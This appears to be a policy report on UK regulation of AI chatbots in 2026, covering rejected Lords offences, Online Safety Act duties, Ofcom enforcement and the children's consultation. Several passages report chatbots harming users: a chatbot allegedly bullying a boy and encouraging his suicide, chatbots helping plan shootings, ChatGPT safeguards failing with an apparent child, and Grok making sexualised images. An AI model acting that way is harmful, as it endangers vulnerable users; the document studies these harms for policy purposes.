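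Colville described a test with one account and one persona. He did not tell peers what the tester typed, how hard the tester pushed, or how often the same approach failed. The test therefore shows that ChatGPT's safeguards could fail badly with an apparent child, but not how often they fail with real children. It also supports the under-18 part of the Lords' plan better than the rest, because much of what Colville described would be harmful to children without being clearly criminal.

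He also said that about a third of under-18s used Google's Gemini and nearly as many used Snapchat's My AI, while only 2% of nine- to 17-year-olds used Replika, a companion app. On these numbers, a law aimed only at companion apps would miss most children who use chatbots. Research by Internet Matters, a charity, had found that two in five children who used chatbots had no concerns about the advice they got.

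In the March debate Kidron described the case of Sewell Setzer, whose mother, Megan Garcia, had come to Parliament two weeks earlier. Kidron said that a chatbot on Character.AI had coerced and bullied the boy and finally encouraged him to kill himself, and that the service had since restricted itself to adults. The case shows why peers cared about manipulation that builds up over a long relationship, which a search for individual illegal messages could easily miss, though one death cannot show how common such harm is.

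The CCDH had published a broader test days before the vote. Kidron told peers, in the debate published by Parallel Parliament, that eight of the ten chatbots tested would help a user prepare for a shooting in the United States, in scenarios that included a school and a synagogue. Because it covered ten products, the test is better evidence of an industry-wide problem than the ChatGPT test, though it does not show that such help would lead to an attack. Kidron argued that the risk was the same in Britain, which is reasonable because the same products are sold here.

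Kidron's weakest example was a Reddit post in which a parent described Amazon's Alexa+ asking a young child inappropriate questions. Nobody in the debate could check it, and Alexa+ had not yet launched in the UK. She also said that 45 expert organisations supported her amendments. That suggests wide concern, but it is not evidence that criminal law would work better than regulation.

### The government's case for regulation

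By April ministers no longer disputed that there was a gap. Hanson told the Lords that the government agreed with Kidron's assessment of it but disagreed about the most effective remedy. He objected that new offences would duplicate the Online Safety Act, leave companies unsure what they had to do, and risk catching people acting in good faith. His main objection was that the offences would not apply overseas, where many of the riskiest services are based.

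The offences would have been hard to enforce against foreign companies, because the six clauses did not mention conduct abroad and prosecutors would have had to get an American director into a British court. Hanson went too far in saying that the offences would not apply at all, since a court might have decided that a company offering a chatbot to people in the UK was making it available there. But regulation is clearly the easier route, because the Act was written to cover foreign services and lets Ofcom act against a company's revenue and its access to the UK.

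He was also right that the offences left a lot unclear. Nobody could say with confidence when an answer became "detrimental to equality of treatment", and the clauses used the Act's definition of illegal content without settling whose intention counts when a chatbot writes the words. But the government's alternative was hardly clearer at that point. Ministers had not written any of the regulations, so companies could not tell what those would require either.

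Sarah Jones, a Home Office minister, told MPs that the government's approach was also broader, because the Lords' clauses would miss image generators used against women and AI toys such as Gabbo. Their definition covered only generative AI designed to respond like a human or hold human-like conversations. That would leave out a simple image generator, but it seems to include a toy that chats with a child, and it would certainly have included Grok. Jones said the amendment that replaced the offences would cover these services, but that amendment only required a report, and the broader coverage comes from section 216A.

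Caroline Dinenage, the Conservative chair of the culture committee, objected that the government was concentrating on taking down illegal content after the event. In the exchange reproduced by Parallel Parliament, she said that nobody waits for a plane to crash before thinking about its safety features. Her objection understated the illegal content duties, which include assessing risks in advance and preventing crime. The comparison fits addictive or manipulative design much better. The Lords' plan covered such design for children, but the government's power leaves it out unless it is connected with crime.

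The two routes would also have put pressure on different people. Ofcom mostly pursues companies, and it can demand documents and order changes before anyone has been hurt. Prosecutors would have had to prove to a jury how an AI company had built and tested its product, which is slow and specialised work. But individual directors would have faced the threat of prison, which a rich company cannot pay to remove.

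In the same bill, ministers did accept criminal liability for senior managers whose companies fail to comply with orders to take down intimate images, according to Figueiredo (2026), in *UK plan to criminalize platform bosses over abusive images backed by lawmakers*. This avoids much of the uncertainty that Hanson complained about, because the company learns from the order what it has to do before anyone can be prosecuted.

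### How the offences fell

Peers had passed the first of the six clauses by 203 votes to 148, defeating the government. On 14 April the Commons rejected all six and replaced them with a duty to report on progress. Parallel Parliament's record shows that MPs held recorded votes on several other Lords amendments that evening but not on these, so there are no figures for how many MPs supported the offences.

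Chi Onwurah, the Labour chair of the science committee, accepted the government's decision but told Jones that where the Act already covered a chatbot, enforcement was "slow and ponderous or non-existent". She asked for action before the end of the year. Jones promised only to work with DSIT "to do what we can as quickly as we can", according to Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Chi Onwurah contributions to the Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026).

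Two days later Kidron asked the Lords to insist on the offences. She said she had asked for substance throughout but had been "met with process, not action". She also said ministers had agreed to meet her only after tabling their replacement. Baroness Butler-Sloss, a former senior judge, called the government well meaning but weak on action. Peers voted 121 to 115 against insisting.

Conservative absences seem to have decided the vote on the chatbot motion. Less than half an hour earlier, 123 Conservatives had voted in a division on Iran. Only 45 voted on the chatbot motion, all of them with Kidron, and seven more would have been enough for her to win. A win would only have sent the bill back to the Commons, where the government had a large majority.

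Kidron got some concessions from the government, though families did not get the right to go to court. The reporting duty became section 249 of the Crime and Policing Act. Hanson also said the government intended to show draft regulations to the relevant select committees in both Houses, opposition spokespeople and Kidron before laying them. This could matter more than the report, because comments on an early draft could still change the text, but the law does not require the government to share drafts.

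The parliamentary record shows that MPs rejected the Lords' clauses and that peers did not insist on them, and the enacted Act contains the reporting duty that replaced them. Some lawyers' notes have since wrongly suggested a different outcome. Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026 intimate image abuse and AI risks* lists a new criminal offence of developing or making available certain AI chatbots among the Act's contents. On 11 June, six weeks after Royal Assent, RPC still described the clauses as on their way to the Commons. The mistakes are understandable, because a House of Commons Library briefing (2026), written before the Commons vote, correctly listed the chatbot offences among the changes peers had made.

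### The offences for image generators

Parliament did create offences for two kinds of AI tool. Section 72 of the Crime and Policing Act, *Child sexual abuse image-generators*, makes it a crime to make or adapt "a thing" for creating CSAM or helping to create it, or to possess, supply or offer to supply such a thing. The maximum sentence is five years, and the offence extends to the whole of the UK, according to the UK Government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*. The official text marks section 72 as "prospective", meaning it is not yet in force.

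The offence lets police act against a tool without waiting for someone to use it. Suppose a man takes a freely available image model, trains it further on abuse images and gives copies to others. He would commit the offence by adapting the model and again by supplying it, and each person who kept a copy could be guilty of possession, even if police never found an image the model had made.

Section 99, *Purported intimate image generators* (2026), deals with nudification tools, which produce fake intimate images of real people. Hanson and Levitt explained in their letter to the Conservatives that the government had written the clause partly in response to an amendment from Baroness Bertin, a Conservative peer who had led a review of pornography. The section covers people who make, adapt or supply the tools but, unlike the CSAM offence, does not cover people who merely possess them.

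MPs also removed an offence of possessing nudification software, which peers had voted to add. Baroness Levitt, the justice minister, said that people usually access these tools online and do not possess them in the legal sense. She also argued that the ban on supply, together with the illegal content duties, would effectively ban the tools. That argument depends partly on regulations that ministers have not yet made. Levitt said that chatbots would have to stop people making such images "when chatbots come into the scope" of the Online Safety Act, and the regulations are needed to bring them in.

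### Testing models for abuse images

A child-protection organisation may need to possess an image generator to learn what it can do, but without an exemption it would risk prosecution under an offence of possessing one. The UK Government's policy paper on the bill describes defences for Ofcom and the intelligence agencies, and a power for the Secretary of State to permit other organisations to possess these generators for an appropriate purpose, such as testing what models can do to prevent future crime.

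The power to authorise testing makes testing possible but does not require it. A company can choose not to find out whether its model can produce CSAM without breaking a rule of this kind. Kidron's amendment 209 would have required the company to find out, at least through a risk assessment, and would have complemented the testing power well.

### Why a general chatbot may escape

The CSAM offence depends on what the tool was made or adapted for. When a chatbot can also write, translate, answer questions and edit photographs, misuse by some people does not show that its maker built it for abuse. In Grok's case, a prosecutor would have to prove more than that people had used it to make sexualised images of children.

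A prosecutor could still argue that a company which adds a feature knowing that users will create the images with it has adapted its product for that purpose. Section 72 refers to a thing made or adapted "for use for creating" the images, and does not say that this must be its only or main use. The argument might work against a firm that advertised the feature for abuse or ignored months of clear evidence. It is much harder to make against a company that bans the images in its terms and has filters, even poor ones.

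The nudification offence raises a similar difficulty, and MPs warned in January that a ban on such tools might miss Grok. Levitt's account of the plan suggests that ministers did not expect the offence to be enough, since they were relying on the Online Safety Act to deal with chatbots that make the images. The possession offence that MPs rejected would have gone a little further. One part covered only software whose "primary purpose" was to make intimate images, but another applied to anyone who possessed software and intended to use it that way, whatever the software was for. That would have covered some users of general tools, though not the companies that make them.

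A duty to assess risk does not depend on a tool's purpose, because a provider has to consider what people might do with its service as well as what it built the service for. If ministers use section 216A to give AI services the duties of user-to-user services, Grok's app would have to meet that duty. But the power covers only internet services. In committee, Kidron had cited Stable Diffusion, a downloadable image model that the BBC found people using to make CSAM in 2023. Once someone runs a model like that on a home computer, Ofcom may have no service to regulate, and the law's main tools are the criminal offences that apply to whoever adapts the model or makes the images.

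## How illegal content duties would apply to a chatbot and be enforced

Wren is a hypothetical companion app that plays the part of a friend. It writes every answer from its own model and can draw pictures or alter photographs that a user sends it. It can't search the web, its users can't share anything with each other, and its filters stop it from making pornography. The Online Safety Act currently gives Wren's provider no duties, so any future duties depend on regulations that ministers have not published. This example assumes that ministers copy the duties of user-to-user services, although they could choose the lighter search duties or write new ones.

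### Wren's risk assessment

User-to-user providers already have to assess each kind of priority illegal content separately. Wren's provider would probably look hardest at encouraging suicide and encouraging serious self-harm. The latter became a priority offence after a government decision in December 2025, according to Ofcom's (2023) implementation plan, last updated in July 2026. The provider would also have to consider what users might do with the app, such as writing messages for a romance fraud or undressing a colleague in a photograph. The law firm Osborne Clarke reports that creating a fake intimate image of an adult, or asking for one, will also become a priority offence.

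The provider would not need to find an illegal conversation first. Ofcom's *Illegal Content Judgements Guidance* (2026) tells companies to work with probabilities at this stage. A company that offers livestreaming, for example, should recognise that people may use it for child abuse even if the company can't identify any illegal streams. Wren's provider would likewise have to treat photo editing as a risk because of what the feature makes possible. If its testers got past the filter on pornography, the existing age-check duty would also apply.

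Ofcom publishes a register of risks and "risk profiles" for different kinds of service to help existing providers. Section 216A lets ministers make Ofcom do the same for AI services. This would help small companies, which see only their own users, because Ofcom can gather evidence from the whole industry.

A poor assessment can be a breach even if nobody has come to harm. *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, the law firm Reed Smith's log of Ofcom's work, describes a dispute with the provider of Im.ge, an image-hosting site. Ofcom issued a provisional notice in February 2026, and the provider responded with a risk assessment. In July, Ofcom withdrew the first notice and issued another because it provisionally considered the new assessment inadequate too.

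### Filtering requests and answers

Wren's provider would next have to take proportionate steps to reduce the risks it had found. It could train the model to refuse certain requests, limit what the bot's characters do, or ban users who keep asking for illegal material. It would probably also use a request filter, which checks what the user types or uploads before the model responds, and an output filter, which checks the model's answer before the user sees it.

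The two filters would serve different duties. The output filter would help stop users encountering illegal content, and the request filter would help stop them using Wren to commit crimes. Suppose a man asks for 50 friendly messages to send to lonely pensioners, and mentions that he will ask them for money later. An output filter would not flag the messages, because only the request reveals the fraud. Under the search duties, the provider would have much less legal reason to check requests.

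Companion apps pose a further difficulty because harm can build up over weeks. A filter that checks one message at a time could miss a bot that slowly persuades a user that death would be a relief. Checking whole conversations would work better but would intrude more on users' privacy. A filter that blocked every mention of suicide would also stop a grieving user from talking about a brother's suicide, which is lawful.

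### Reports, records and child abuse material

The existing right to report a fake nude of oneself works on a social network because the victim can find the picture. If a user made the picture on Wren, the victim usually wouldn't know it existed. If the user later posted it elsewhere, she might not be able to tell which app had made it. A reporting button would therefore help Wren's users much more than the people they used Wren against.

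Written records would matter more for Wren than for a public forum, because Ofcom can't look through private chats to see how well the safeguards work. Ofcom obtained 104 risk assessment records from providers in 2025 and asked for another round between May and July 2026. It can also test products itself. Reed Smith reports that in June 2026 Ofcom announced research into chatbots' sign-up processes, responses to prompts and safety features.

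Since 7 April 2026, user-to-user providers have also had to report to the National Crime Agency any child sexual abuse content that they detect and have not already reported. A company based abroad has to report only material linked to the UK. The same duty will apply to search services later.

Ministers could extend this duty to Wren, but the part of section 216A that deals with it refers only to AI-generated abuse content. Wren's provider might therefore have to report an abuse image that its model generated but not a real photograph of abuse that a user uploaded for editing. The photograph would be more urgent to report, because it may show a child who is still in danger, so ministers would have good reason to cover uploads as well. The section's wider power over criminal use of AI services probably allows them to.

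### Whose intention counts

For many crimes, the same words can be legal or illegal depending on what the person meant by them. Providers can't examine every post as a court would, so the Act gives them a simpler test. They must treat content as illegal if they have "reasonable grounds to infer" that every element of an offence is present, including the state of mind, and no reasonable grounds to infer that a defence would succeed. Ofcom points out that this is easier to meet than the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt.

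A model has no intention that a court would recognise, and the law firm Winston Taylor observed that the Act's definition of illegal content does not settle whose intention counts instead. But section 192, in Part 11 of the Act, requires a provider judging content from a bot to consider the conduct or state of mind of the person who "may be assumed to control" it. If the provider knows who actually controls the bot, it may have to consider that person's instead.

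This rule suits a spam bot on a social network, because somebody set the bot up to deceive people and the provider can infer that purpose. It works badly for Wren. Suppose the app tells a despairing user that he should go through with killing himself. Under the Suicide Act 1961, it is a crime to do something intended to encourage or assist another person's suicide. If the company controls Wren, it almost certainly had no such intention. If the user controls Wren through his messages, no other person is involved. The provider could therefore argue that even an answer this harmful is not illegal content.

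Section 226 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* has a clearer rule about control, under which anyone who makes a generating tool available on a service counts as controlling what it generates. But the rule applies only to two subsections that help decide who a service's provider is. Extending it to section 192 would establish that Wren's company was in control, but not that it had a criminal intention.

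Ministers could solve the problem by making the test whether a person who deliberately sent the same words would be committing a crime. Section 216A lets them amend any provision that mentions a bot, which includes the rule in section 192. The power exists to reduce harm from illegal content, and this change would make more content illegal, so a company might challenge it in court. But section 216A also expressly lets ministers change definitions, which would give the government a good defence.

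Images of child sexual abuse are much easier to judge. Possessing them is a crime in itself, so Wren's provider would not need to work out why the model generated the image. Criminal use is also easier to judge, because the fraudster who asks for the messages is a person with his own purpose.

Providers could also avoid the problem in practice. Ofcom accepts that existing providers need not judge whether each item is illegal if their own terms ban a wider range of material and they apply those terms properly. Wren's provider could forbid the bot to encourage suicide in any circumstances, as most responsible companies probably would. The legal definition would still matter for a company that refused, because Ofcom would have to show that the duties covered the bot's answer before punishing the company for allowing it.

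### Content made for one user

The duty to remove illegal content swiftly is designed for content that stays where other people can find it. An illegal answer from Wren has usually done its harm by the time the user reports it. Deleting it from the chat history would at least stop the user from going back to a set of instructions, but the model could still give much the same answer to the next person who asked.

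A provider could usefully respond to a report by finding out why its safeguards failed and correcting them. It might reproduce the conversation, adjust the filter and check that similar requests no longer work. Providers already covered by the Act must take proportionate measures to prevent illegal content, and part of this duty could carry over. Regulations could explicitly require an AI provider to stop its service from generating the same kind of content again, since section 216A allows preventive duties for all illegal AI-generated content.

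### The case for tailored rules

Lauro Fava, the technology lawyer who doubted that ministers could simply add chatbots to the Act, also thought that a separate set of rules would make a complicated law worse. He told Pinsent Masons, his own firm's news service, that the Act was very complex yet still criticised as inadequate. He preferred laws that set objectives and let platforms find the solutions that suit them. He argued that such laws are quicker to pass and "much less prone to being outpaced by technological advancements".

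The problems with intention and removal support his argument for tailored rules. His criticism of prescriptive law is less convincing for the main duties, which already set broad objectives and require proportionate measures. Much of the complexity is in the definitions and Ofcom's codes, and some of that detail helps companies. A small firm told only to "prevent illegal content" might spend more on lawyers than one given a list of recommended measures.

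Section 216A, which the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* added, is the closest thing to a government answer to Fava's concerns. It lets ministers vary the duties, which addresses his concern that rules for social media won't fit chatbots. It does not address his concern about complexity, and could make the rules more complex. For example, ChatGPT's provider might have search duties for answers based on web results and separate AI duties for all other answers, so its staff would need to know how ChatGPT had produced an answer to tell which rules applied.

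### Ofcom's measures of 2026

Ofcom has spent much of 2026 strengthening the measures it expects from services the Act already covers. None of these measures applies to Wren, but Ofcom would probably start from them if it wrote a code for chatbots.

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Hash matching to find known intimate images shared without consent | In force since 30 September 2026 for certain higher-risk user-to-user services and large general search services |
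| Removal of reported intimate images within 48 hours | Enacted in April 2026; Ofcom plans to consult on matching code changes by the end of the year |
| Wider hash matching for CSAM, and technology to find new CSAM images | Before Parliament; expected to take effect in February 2027 |
| Bans for users who generate, share or upload child sexual exploitation and abuse content | Before Parliament; expected to take effect in February 2027 |

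Ofcom's *Detecting intimate image abuse* (2026) explains that generative AI is making this abuse more common. Ofcom wants services to use a database at least as good as StopNCII.org, the leading one. Checking against a database works for an image that people keep reposting, but a picture that Wren has just made will not be in any database. A chatbot provider could still check the photographs that users upload, which would catch someone who tried to alter a known image but not someone who started from a colleague's holiday photograph.

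The 48-hour rule also fits chatbots poorly. Osborne Clarke explains that it requires a user-to-user service to take down an intimate image within 48 hours of a report, and a search service to make sure people can no longer find it there. Ministers can also appoint "trusted flaggers" to report images and set up a register of images that services must remove. These measures help a woman once a picture of her is circulating. If Wren's users can't publish anything, its provider has nothing to take down except a copy in one person's chat history. It is unclear when the duty will take effect.

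Technology that recognises new abuse images would be much more useful, because a provider could check every picture before the user saw it. But Martin (2026) reported in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* that the new measure covers only content that users share publicly. Conversations with Wren are private, so copying the measure unchanged would exclude nearly everything the app produced. Ofcom could reasonably go further with a chatbot's own pictures than with private messages, because checking the chatbot's pictures does not require the company to read people's messages to each other.

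User bans could apply to chatbots almost unchanged. Murray told Parliament that the recommendation covers people who "generate" child abuse content as well as those who share or upload it, so it already covers offenders who use an image generator. A ban's effectiveness would depend on how well the provider could recognise a banned person opening a new account.

Ofcom offers less guidance on filtering text, which is most of what a companion bot produces. It dropped a plan to make platforms detect fraud automatically, and Martin quotes it as having "a high degree of confidence" only in tools for CSAM images. It will consult in spring 2027 on using detection technology against other harms. If ministers regulated chatbots before then, providers might have to choose their own text filters with little guidance on how accurate they should be.

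### How an Ofcom case proceeds

Ofcom sometimes raises concerns with a company before opening a formal investigation. In April 2026 it told Mega, which runs the file-sharing service Transfer.it, that it was concerned about the service's CSAM risk assessment. Mega revised the assessment and introduced hash matching, and by September Ofcom had decided to take no further action, according to Reed Smith. A chatbot company that cooperated could expect similar treatment.

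If a company does not cooperate, the case against the nudification site Undress.cc shows what can follow. Ofcom's *Investigation whether Itai Tech Ltd has failed to comply* (2025) records the main steps:

- On 9 May 2025, Ofcom opened an investigation into the site's lack of effective age checks.
- On 24 June, it sent the provider, Itai Tech, a legally binding demand for information. The company did not answer in time, so Ofcom began investigating that failure as well.
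- On 17 September, it issued a provisional notice with its evidence and proposed action. The company had 20 working days to respond, and finally supplied the missing information.
- On 20 November, it issued its final decision, with a fine of £50,000 over the age checks and £5,000 over the information demand.
- On 15 January 2026, it closed the case. Itai Tech had paid.

The information demand would be especially important in a case against Wren because Ofcom would need test results, records of filter failures and internal discussions of known risks, most of which only the company would have. A £5,000 fine is a weak incentive to hand over evidence that could lead to a much larger fine. Ofcom has since imposed heavier penalties, including £30,000 on the provider of the pornography site Xgroovy, plus a possible £200 for each day it failed to answer.

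### The record with AI services

Ofcom took just over six months to reach its final decision against Itai Tech, but BBC News' *Deepfake 'nudify' site fined £55,000 over lack of age checks* reported that the company had made the site unavailable in the UK shortly after the investigation began in May, and had later applied to remove itself from the UK register of companies. Ofcom took the block into account when it set the fine.

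The case was a fairly quick success for British children, but it achieved much less for the women in the photographs because it was only about who could see pornography. Ofcom did not have to decide whether the site should have stopped people from undressing women without their consent. Someone abroad, or someone in Britain with a VPN, could still use the site on a photograph of a woman in Leeds.

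The investigation of Joi.com, an AI companion site run by Novi, was also about pornography and children. SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service* (2026) put the site's audience in late 2025 at nearly 6.5 million monthly users worldwide, including 100,000 to 300,000 in the UK. According to Reed Smith, Novi introduced age checks, and Ofcom closed the case on 31 July, six and a half months after opening it, without deciding whether the company had broken the law.

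A third case concerned pornhaven.ai, whose name suggests AI-made pornography, although Ofcom calls it only an adult site. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into Duplanto Ltd’s compliance* (2025), the case opened on 30 July 2025, five days after the relevant duty took effect. The provider soon blocked UK users, but Ofcom did not close the case until the following March, again without findings.

In all three cases the company changed its service, so Ofcom has shown that it can influence small AI companies. But age checks are unusually easy to investigate, because an official can visit a site and see within minutes whether it asks for proof of age. Ofcom would have to test many conversations, study the company's records and perhaps argue about intention to decide whether Wren's safeguards against encouraging suicide were proportionate. That would probably take longer than six months. Apart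 from the investigation of X, Ofcom does not seem to have brought a case against an AI service under the illegal content duties.

Ofcom's work on image-sharing websites is closer to the harm in the Grok case. Its *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026) began on 9 September, three weeks before the new hash-matching measures took effect. Ofcom contacted 25 services it considered high-risk. Several started to adopt the StopNCII system and several others blocked UK users. On 26 October, Ofcom opened investigations into the providers of two adult services. This shows that Ofcom can act quickly on illegal content when a code recommends a specific measure, but it has no such measure for a chatbot's private answers.

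### Two maximum fines

The Act's maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. If Wren's provider had qualifying revenue of £50 million, 10% would be only £5 million, so the company could in theory be fined £18 million, or 36% of a year's revenue. For a firm with £2 billion, the maximum would be £200 million.

The two figures are equal at a revenue of £180 million. Below that point, the smaller the company, the larger the maximum fine is as a share of its revenue, which lets Ofcom seriously threaten a small firm with a dangerous product. In practice, it has imposed far smaller fines. The £50,000 fine for Undress.cc's missing age checks was less than 0.3% of £18 million.

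Collecting the money is a greater problem. Oliver Griffiths, who leads Ofcom's online safety work, told a Lords committee in a letter dated 6 October 2026 and headed *Online Safety Act* that Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, worth more than £7 million in total. Only two providers had paid, and their combined £135,000 was less than 2% of the total. That sum matches the fines on Itai Tech (£55,000) and First Time Videos, a pornography company (£80,000), so one of the two that paid appears to be an AI service.

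Griffiths said that most of Ofcom's early cases involved small, risky services based overseas. If a company has assets in the UK, Ofcom can get a court judgment and send bailiffs. If it has none, Ofcom may have to trace its owners through foreign agencies and rely on a foreign court to recognise the British judgment. He expected larger firms to be more likely to pay. Fines should therefore work better against companies such as OpenAI and Google than against obscure companion apps.

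### Blocking orders and companies abroad

Ofcom cannot have a service blocked just because it has not paid a fine. Griffiths told the committee that the service must still be breaking its duties when Ofcom applies to the court. A foreign company can therefore refuse to pay, block UK users and avoid a blocking order. Ofcom also cannot get an order in advance against a site that has left the UK but could easily return.

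The case of an online suicide forum shows the effect of these limits. Reed Smith reports that the forum was linked to more than 130 deaths in the UK, and that Ofcom fined its provider £950,000 in May 2026 for breaking the illegal content duties. The provider then blocked most UK users. Some could still get in through VPNs, and a very small number of existing users kept their access, but in July Ofcom decided it would not be appropriate to seek a court order. Ofcom called the result "the fullest extent of what can currently be achieved" under the Act.

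If Wren's provider were abroad, it could also respond by blocking users in Britain. People there would be safer, though a determined user could get round the block, and those who relied on the app for company would suddenly lose it. For most companion apps, this would still be a reasonable outcome if the provider refused to make the product safe. But a block would do little to stop people abroad from using an image generator to target people in Britain.

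Ofcom has asked for stronger powers. Griffiths suggested letting courts block services over unpaid fines, making urgent orders easier to get, and allowing an order to cover copies of a blocked site without a new hearing. He also raised the idea of letting Ofcom require temporary action in urgent cases without going to court first, since that is never especially fast. Section 216A might allow ministers to include some of these changes in the rules for AI services, because it lets them give Ofcom enforcement powers "corresponding or similar" to its existing ones. Ofcom could then have stronger powers over a small companion app than over a social network with millions of users, unless Parliament changed the law for both.

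## The children's consultation and the chatbot rules that followed

Starmer's February package promised rules on illegal content, but left the question of how far the law should limit children's use of chatbots when no crime is involved to a public consultation. It also covered ways to stop children getting round any limits. In June and July 2026 the government announced that it would bar under-18s from sexualised chatbots and require other chatbots to give them regular breaks. It did not adopt a general ban for under-16s. None of the new rules is in force, and they depend on regulations under a different Act from the one containing the illegal content power.

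### What the consultation asked

DSIT ran the consultation, "Growing up in the online world", from 2 March to 26 May 2026. Most of the public argument was about banning under-16s from social media, but five of the consultation's questions were about chatbots and another five were about ways to get around age limits, mainly VPNs.

The chatbot questions covered benefits to children, risky features, whether chatbots or some of their functions should have minimum ages, and the likely effects of such limits. DSIT explained that some risks come from how a chatbot interacts with a child rather than from any particular content. Its main example was emotional dependence, which the illegal content duties would do little to address because it can grow through months of friendly, lawful conversation.

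DSIT cited a 2025 review led by Professor Amy Orben, which found little high-quality evidence on whether social media, smartphones or AI chatbots harm children's mental health, but noted that this does not rule out a causal link. Ministers were therefore deciding largely on precaution and on what people told them, so it matters who responded to the consultation.

### Who answered

The government has often cited the consultation's total of more than 116,000 responses. DSIT's *Summary of evidence document* (2026) gives the exact figure as 116,211 and shows that it combines several very different things.

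| Kind of response | Number |
|---|---|
| Parents' and carers' questionnaire | 39,116 |
| Campaign emails with a standard text | 33,141 |
| Full questionnaire | 24,534 |
| Survey panel of children and young people | 9,017 |
| Children and young people's questionnaire | 5,113 |
| Survey panel of parents | 5,011 |
| Individual emails | 279 |

More than a quarter of the responses were copies of one campaign email. Only 12% came from the two panels, whose members the research company Savanta had chosen to represent the country.

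Consultation replies come from people who care enough to respond, rather than from a sample meant to resemble the whole population, as in a poll. A large number of replies does not correct for this. DSIT acknowledged that families from poorer backgrounds were underrepresented and that consultations "are not representative polls".

In the full questionnaire, 19% of respondents opposed any minimum age or feature limit for chatbots. The figure was 8% among parents and about 27% among everyone else. The overall result therefore depends on the mix of respondents, and would have looked more favourable to restrictions if more parents had replied.

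The wording also affects how the results should be read. One question asked which chatbot features were "most risky" for children and let people tick as many of the 12 listed features as they liked. Each was ticked by more than half of respondents. The results are a reasonable guide to which features worry people more than others, but a poor guide to how serious they think each risk is.

DSIT used Consult, the government's own AI tool, to find common themes in the written answers and count how often they came up. Officials checked the themes and read the 279 individual emails themselves. DSIT reported the counts in broad bands, so "some" means 26–45% of responses and "few" means 6–10%.

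### The age limit for sexualised chatbots

The government announced its first decisions on 15 June, alongside the social media ban. According to DSIT's *Social media to be banned for under-16s in landmark government move* (2026), "romantic companion" chatbots designed to simulate sexual relationships or roleplay would have to enforce a minimum age of 18. Other chatbots would have to restrict similar features for under-18s.

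Restricting chatbots' ability to produce mature content, such as sexual roleplay, had the clearest support. In the full questionnaire, 80% of those who answered the question on risky features chose this one, as did 87% of parents. One organisation told DSIT that it had tested 59 companion platforms and found sexualised content on the landing pages of half of them, with no age check.

The rule would also cover chatbots that describe sex only in writing, which the Online Safety Act's age checks for pornography do not. The June announcement made no exception for text. It covered general assistants as well as specialist apps, so a company could not avoid the rule just by showing that sexual roleplay was a small part of its product.

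It is less clear whether the age limit will cover romantic roleplay without sexual content. In the questionnaire, 82% chose the imitation of romantic relationships as a risk, slightly more than chose sexual content. But when DSIT restated the decision in July, it described the age limit as applying to services that "primarily offer sexualised content" and did not use the word "romantic". A chatbot that tells a 14-year-old it loves her might therefore remain available to her, provided it avoids sex. The regulations will have to settle this and also separate sexual roleplay from sex education, because a 15-year-old may have good reasons to ask a chatbot about contraception.

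### Breaks, mental health advice and the business exemption

DSIT published further decisions in July, the month Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister. All under-18s will have to take regular breaks when they use chatbots. DSIT said this would encourage healthier habits and guard against emotional attachment. An expert panel chaired by Professor Russell Viner will help DSIT decide how frequent and long the breaks should be.

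DSIT supported the decision with figures about related concerns. Of the 16- to 21-year-olds who responded, 59% wanted restrictions on chatbots that encourage longer conversations. In the full questionnaire, 80% of respondents saw particular risks in chatbots that mimic friendship, and 68% of 16- to 21-year-olds in the children's consultation agreed. But the chatbot questions in the full questionnaire did not mention breaks, so these answers show concern about chatbots but not support for breaks.

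Some evidence suggests that interruptions reduce use. The consultation paper described a Danish study in which 269 teenagers had to wait six seconds before opening TikTok, Snapchat or Instagram and were asked how long they planned to stay. Their use fell by 31–36%. However, the study tested a pause before opening a social media app, not a break during a conversation with a chatbot. The government's own pilots, with around 300 teenagers, also tested only limits on social media.

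A break also leaves the chatbot unchanged. Once the break ended, it could still flatter a lonely child, remember her secrets and ask another question to keep her talking. She could also use the break to open a different chatbot. A rigid timer might cut off a child who had just started to describe suicidal thoughts, though the regulations could require the chatbot to direct her to human help first.

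The Department for Education already had stricter standards for AI products in schools, which rule out manipulative design, first-person language and language that simulates emotion. One respondent to the consultation wanted all chatbots to meet them. DSIT was cautious because a human persona can be useful in some supervised settings, such as practising a foreign language. This is a good argument for an exception, but not for letting a companion app imitate a friend to a child using it alone.

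On mental health, the July document mostly promised further work rather than rules. DSIT said it would act with regulators against chatbots that give children harmful, inaccurate or unverified advice, and would consider every option. One passage mentioned "banning children from certain chatbots" if other measures were not enough, while another referred to banning the services themselves, which would also remove adults' access.

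The figure behind this decision was fairly low, with 18% of 16- to 21-year-olds in the children's consultation indicating that young people see chatbots as a source of emotional or mental health support. Several organisations were still worried. The National Youth Agency said that young people were increasingly turning to chatbots for emotional support, and that this was risky if they had little or no other help. Some civil society groups told DSIT that chatbots could also make vulnerable children less lonely and support them through difficult periods.

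Existing law covers part of the problem. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, which regulates medical devices, can act on a chatbot that claims to diagnose, treat or manage a mental health condition. A general assistant that makes no such claim may fall outside the agency's remit, even if a child asks it the same questions and gets the same advice.

DSIT also exempted chatbots "typically used in business or customer service settings" from the July measures. Industry groups had asked for rules aimed at higher-risk services, and requiring breaks would do little for a child using a bot to track a parcel. General assistants that companies buy for their staff will be harder to classify, since a 17-year-old apprentice may use the same product at work and at home. DSIT left the definitions to the regulations.

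### How many children use chatbots

On 24 November, four months after these decisions, Ofcom published a survey of 2,004 children aged 8 to 17 and their parents, who answered in August and September 2026. Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026) reports that 81% of the children who used the internet had used a chatbot in the previous six months. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* gives the age range for this figure as 11 to 17, which seems to be a mistake because other reports give 8 to 17.

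Among the children who had used a chatbot, 35% did so every day and 82% every week, according to the news site bdnews24.com's (2026) Bengali-language report on the survey. The most common uses were asking questions and exploring interests (54%) and schoolwork (53%). Only 9% used chatbots for company or for someone to talk to, which is about 7% of all the children online.

That share is small, but two children in every class would be a very large number nationally, so companionship is not a minor issue. The figure may also be too low. Children of the Digital Age, which teaches online safety in Ireland, points out that a child who asks a chatbot for personal advice might not call this companionship. Equally, a child might enjoy a fictional conversation without becoming attached. Just over a third of 13- to 17-year-olds had roleplayed with a chatbot, which could mean anything from a fantasy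 adventure to a pretend relationship. The reports give no separate figure for sexual roleplay, which the government plans to stop.

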